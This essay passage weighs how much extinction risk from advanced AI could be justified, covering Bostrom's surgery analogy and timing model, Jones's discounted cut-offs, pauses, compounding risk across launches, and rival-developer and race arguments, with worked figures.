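Nick Bostrom, who had challenged the collider reviewers' use of survival as evidence, gets a much higher figure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares advanced AI with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person alive has about 40 years left. He supposes that AI far more capable than humans could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so that people would live for about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately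 would increase life expectancy if the extinction risk *x* satisfied

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-second century as much as next year. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's assumptions give a cut-off of about 44%. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that most people don't value a very long life in proportion to its length.

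### What waiting would change

The 97% cut-off applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom thinks the real choice is when to launch, because researchers can use a delay to make AI safer. But people die during the delay, at about 2.5% a year in his model. The table shows the best length of delay, with no discounting of later years. The last column, derived from his formula, gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

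| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% of its current level | None | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |

So the option of waiting can cut the acceptable risk from 97% to 3%, even though AI's benefits are the same in every row. A developer who uses those benefits to justify a high risk must also show that safety research is too slow to make a delay worthwhile, and nobody has a reliable figure for how fast that research progresses.

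Bostrom suspects that safety would improve fastest just after developers had built a sufficiently capable system but before they released it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing there, often for a few months or years. He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less scrupulous developers, or let computing power build up so that progress was more abrupt when it resumed. He does not think his models are enough to justify any particular policy.

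Jones likewise acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling, and apply his cut-offs only then. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of the best pauses. With the code corrected, pausing was sometimes the best choice.

None of these cut-offs should apply separately to each new model. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who keep finding good reasons to risk extinction will almost certainly go extinct eventually. Ten launches at Jones's 7.1% cut-off would carry a total risk of about 52%. One reader replied that a successful launch might end the gambles by making the world permanently safe. That is possible, but developers would need evidence of this before treating any launch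 as the last.

### Whose future counts?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied beneath the online version that he would not argue that this is the correct view or the one he would endorse overall. Bostrom's 2003 work showed that if future people count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

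Jones includes future generations but discounts them. At 2% a year, the whole future is worth only as much as the next 50 years would be without discounting. A rate of 0.01% would lower his 7.1% cut-off for infinite wealth to about 0.07%, and the cut-off approaches zero as the rate does. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the cut-offs.

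Jones found an exception in which caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. If AI lengthens lives, all the later generations would live longer too. With the discount rate close to zero, his cut-off rises above 90%. That figure depends partly on birth rates staying the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. But both examples assume people would never get longer lives without taking the risk. If humanity has thousands of years ahead of it, getting longer lives a few decades late would matter very little by comparison.

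People alive today would also disagree about the limit. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left could accept a risk of up to 80% by Bostrom's method, while a child with 80 years left could accept only 20%. Jones finds that poor people have more reason to accept the risk than rich people, since extra income is worth more to them. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. But unlike a surgical patient, who decides only for herself, an AI developer would be choosing for all of these people.

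In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more willing than a younger person to gamble on an early launch. He fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### Could AI prevent more extinction risk than it creates?

AI's benefits could include greater safety. Bostrom suggests that advanced AI could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. *On extinction risk over time and AI* accepts an extinction risk from AI if AI convincingly lowers the total risk of extinction.

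Kent objected to the asteroid test because it used one danger as an excuse for adding another. In principle, that objection would not apply if AI removed more risk than it created, because people would be safer overall, much as a vaccine with rare side effects can save lives.

But AI can justify only as much risk as it can remove. Among the dangers that Freitas-Groff classes as having estimated probabilities, the highest estimate was 0.056% over fifty years. An AI that eliminated that danger could justify an extinction risk of at most 0.056% over the same period, which is nearly 180 times lower than 10%. AI should also get credit only for protection that people could not get more safely another way. For example, governments can work on deflecting asteroids without building a superhuman AI.

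Over a much longer period, the dangers AI might prevent could add up to a large risk, which is a reason to build it eventually but a weak reason to hurry. A danger of 0.056% over fifty years is about one in 90,000 per year, which is roughly the extinction risk people would face from it during a one-year delay. If the risk from AI is 10% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by one percentage point, about 900 times as much. Waiting would continue to reduce the overall extinction risk until the risk from AI was down to about one in 10,000.

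*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the danger of launching AI against the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A risk that high is rational only if the other dangers are much larger than those in Freitas-Groff's class, or if safety research is very slow. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the other dangers are tiny for now, and that the chance of literal extinction from anything except AI will be "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future. AI may also increase these other dangers. Bostrom himself warns that systems just short of full capability could spread the means to make biological weapons or help to trigger a major war.

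The argument for developing AI quickly is therefore mostly that it could save people now alive from ordinary causes of death. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of them die during a year's delay, while the added risk of extinction from causes other than AI is thousands of times smaller.

### If rivals will build it anyway

An AI company may accept all this and still argue that it should continue, because its rivals will build the same technology if it stops. The commenter on the LessWrong post explains that a company's choice depends on what would happen otherwise. If a careless rival would certainly create a 12% risk of extinction, a careful company that could prevent this by launching first, with a 10% risk, would make everyone slightly safer.

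The argument fails if the rival launches anyway. With independent risks of 10% and 12%, the chance that at least one system causes extinction is

1 − 0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 21%.

Entering the race might also make the rival hurry, or force the careful company to cut its own safety work. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, although at most one of them can be right.

Governments can make a similar argument about other countries. The LessWrong post describes a common view in American AI companies that China would use advanced AI to try to take over the world. According to the post, some extinction risk would be acceptable to prevent a fate worse than extinction, if such a fate were likely enough. Compton similarly feared Germany, which had surrendered before the first atomic test in July 1945.

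Binder points out that sharing safety techniques with selfish developers could sometimes increase the danger, because developers who value their own survival should still be willing to take larger risks than would be best for humanity. For example, if a technique lowered the risk from 40% to 20%, a developer might launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

A company that is ahead can use its lead to pause for extra safety work without losing first place. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

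The rival-developer argument would not apply while such an agreement held. A company that relies on that argument should therefore be willing to say in advance what agreement would be enough for it to stop.
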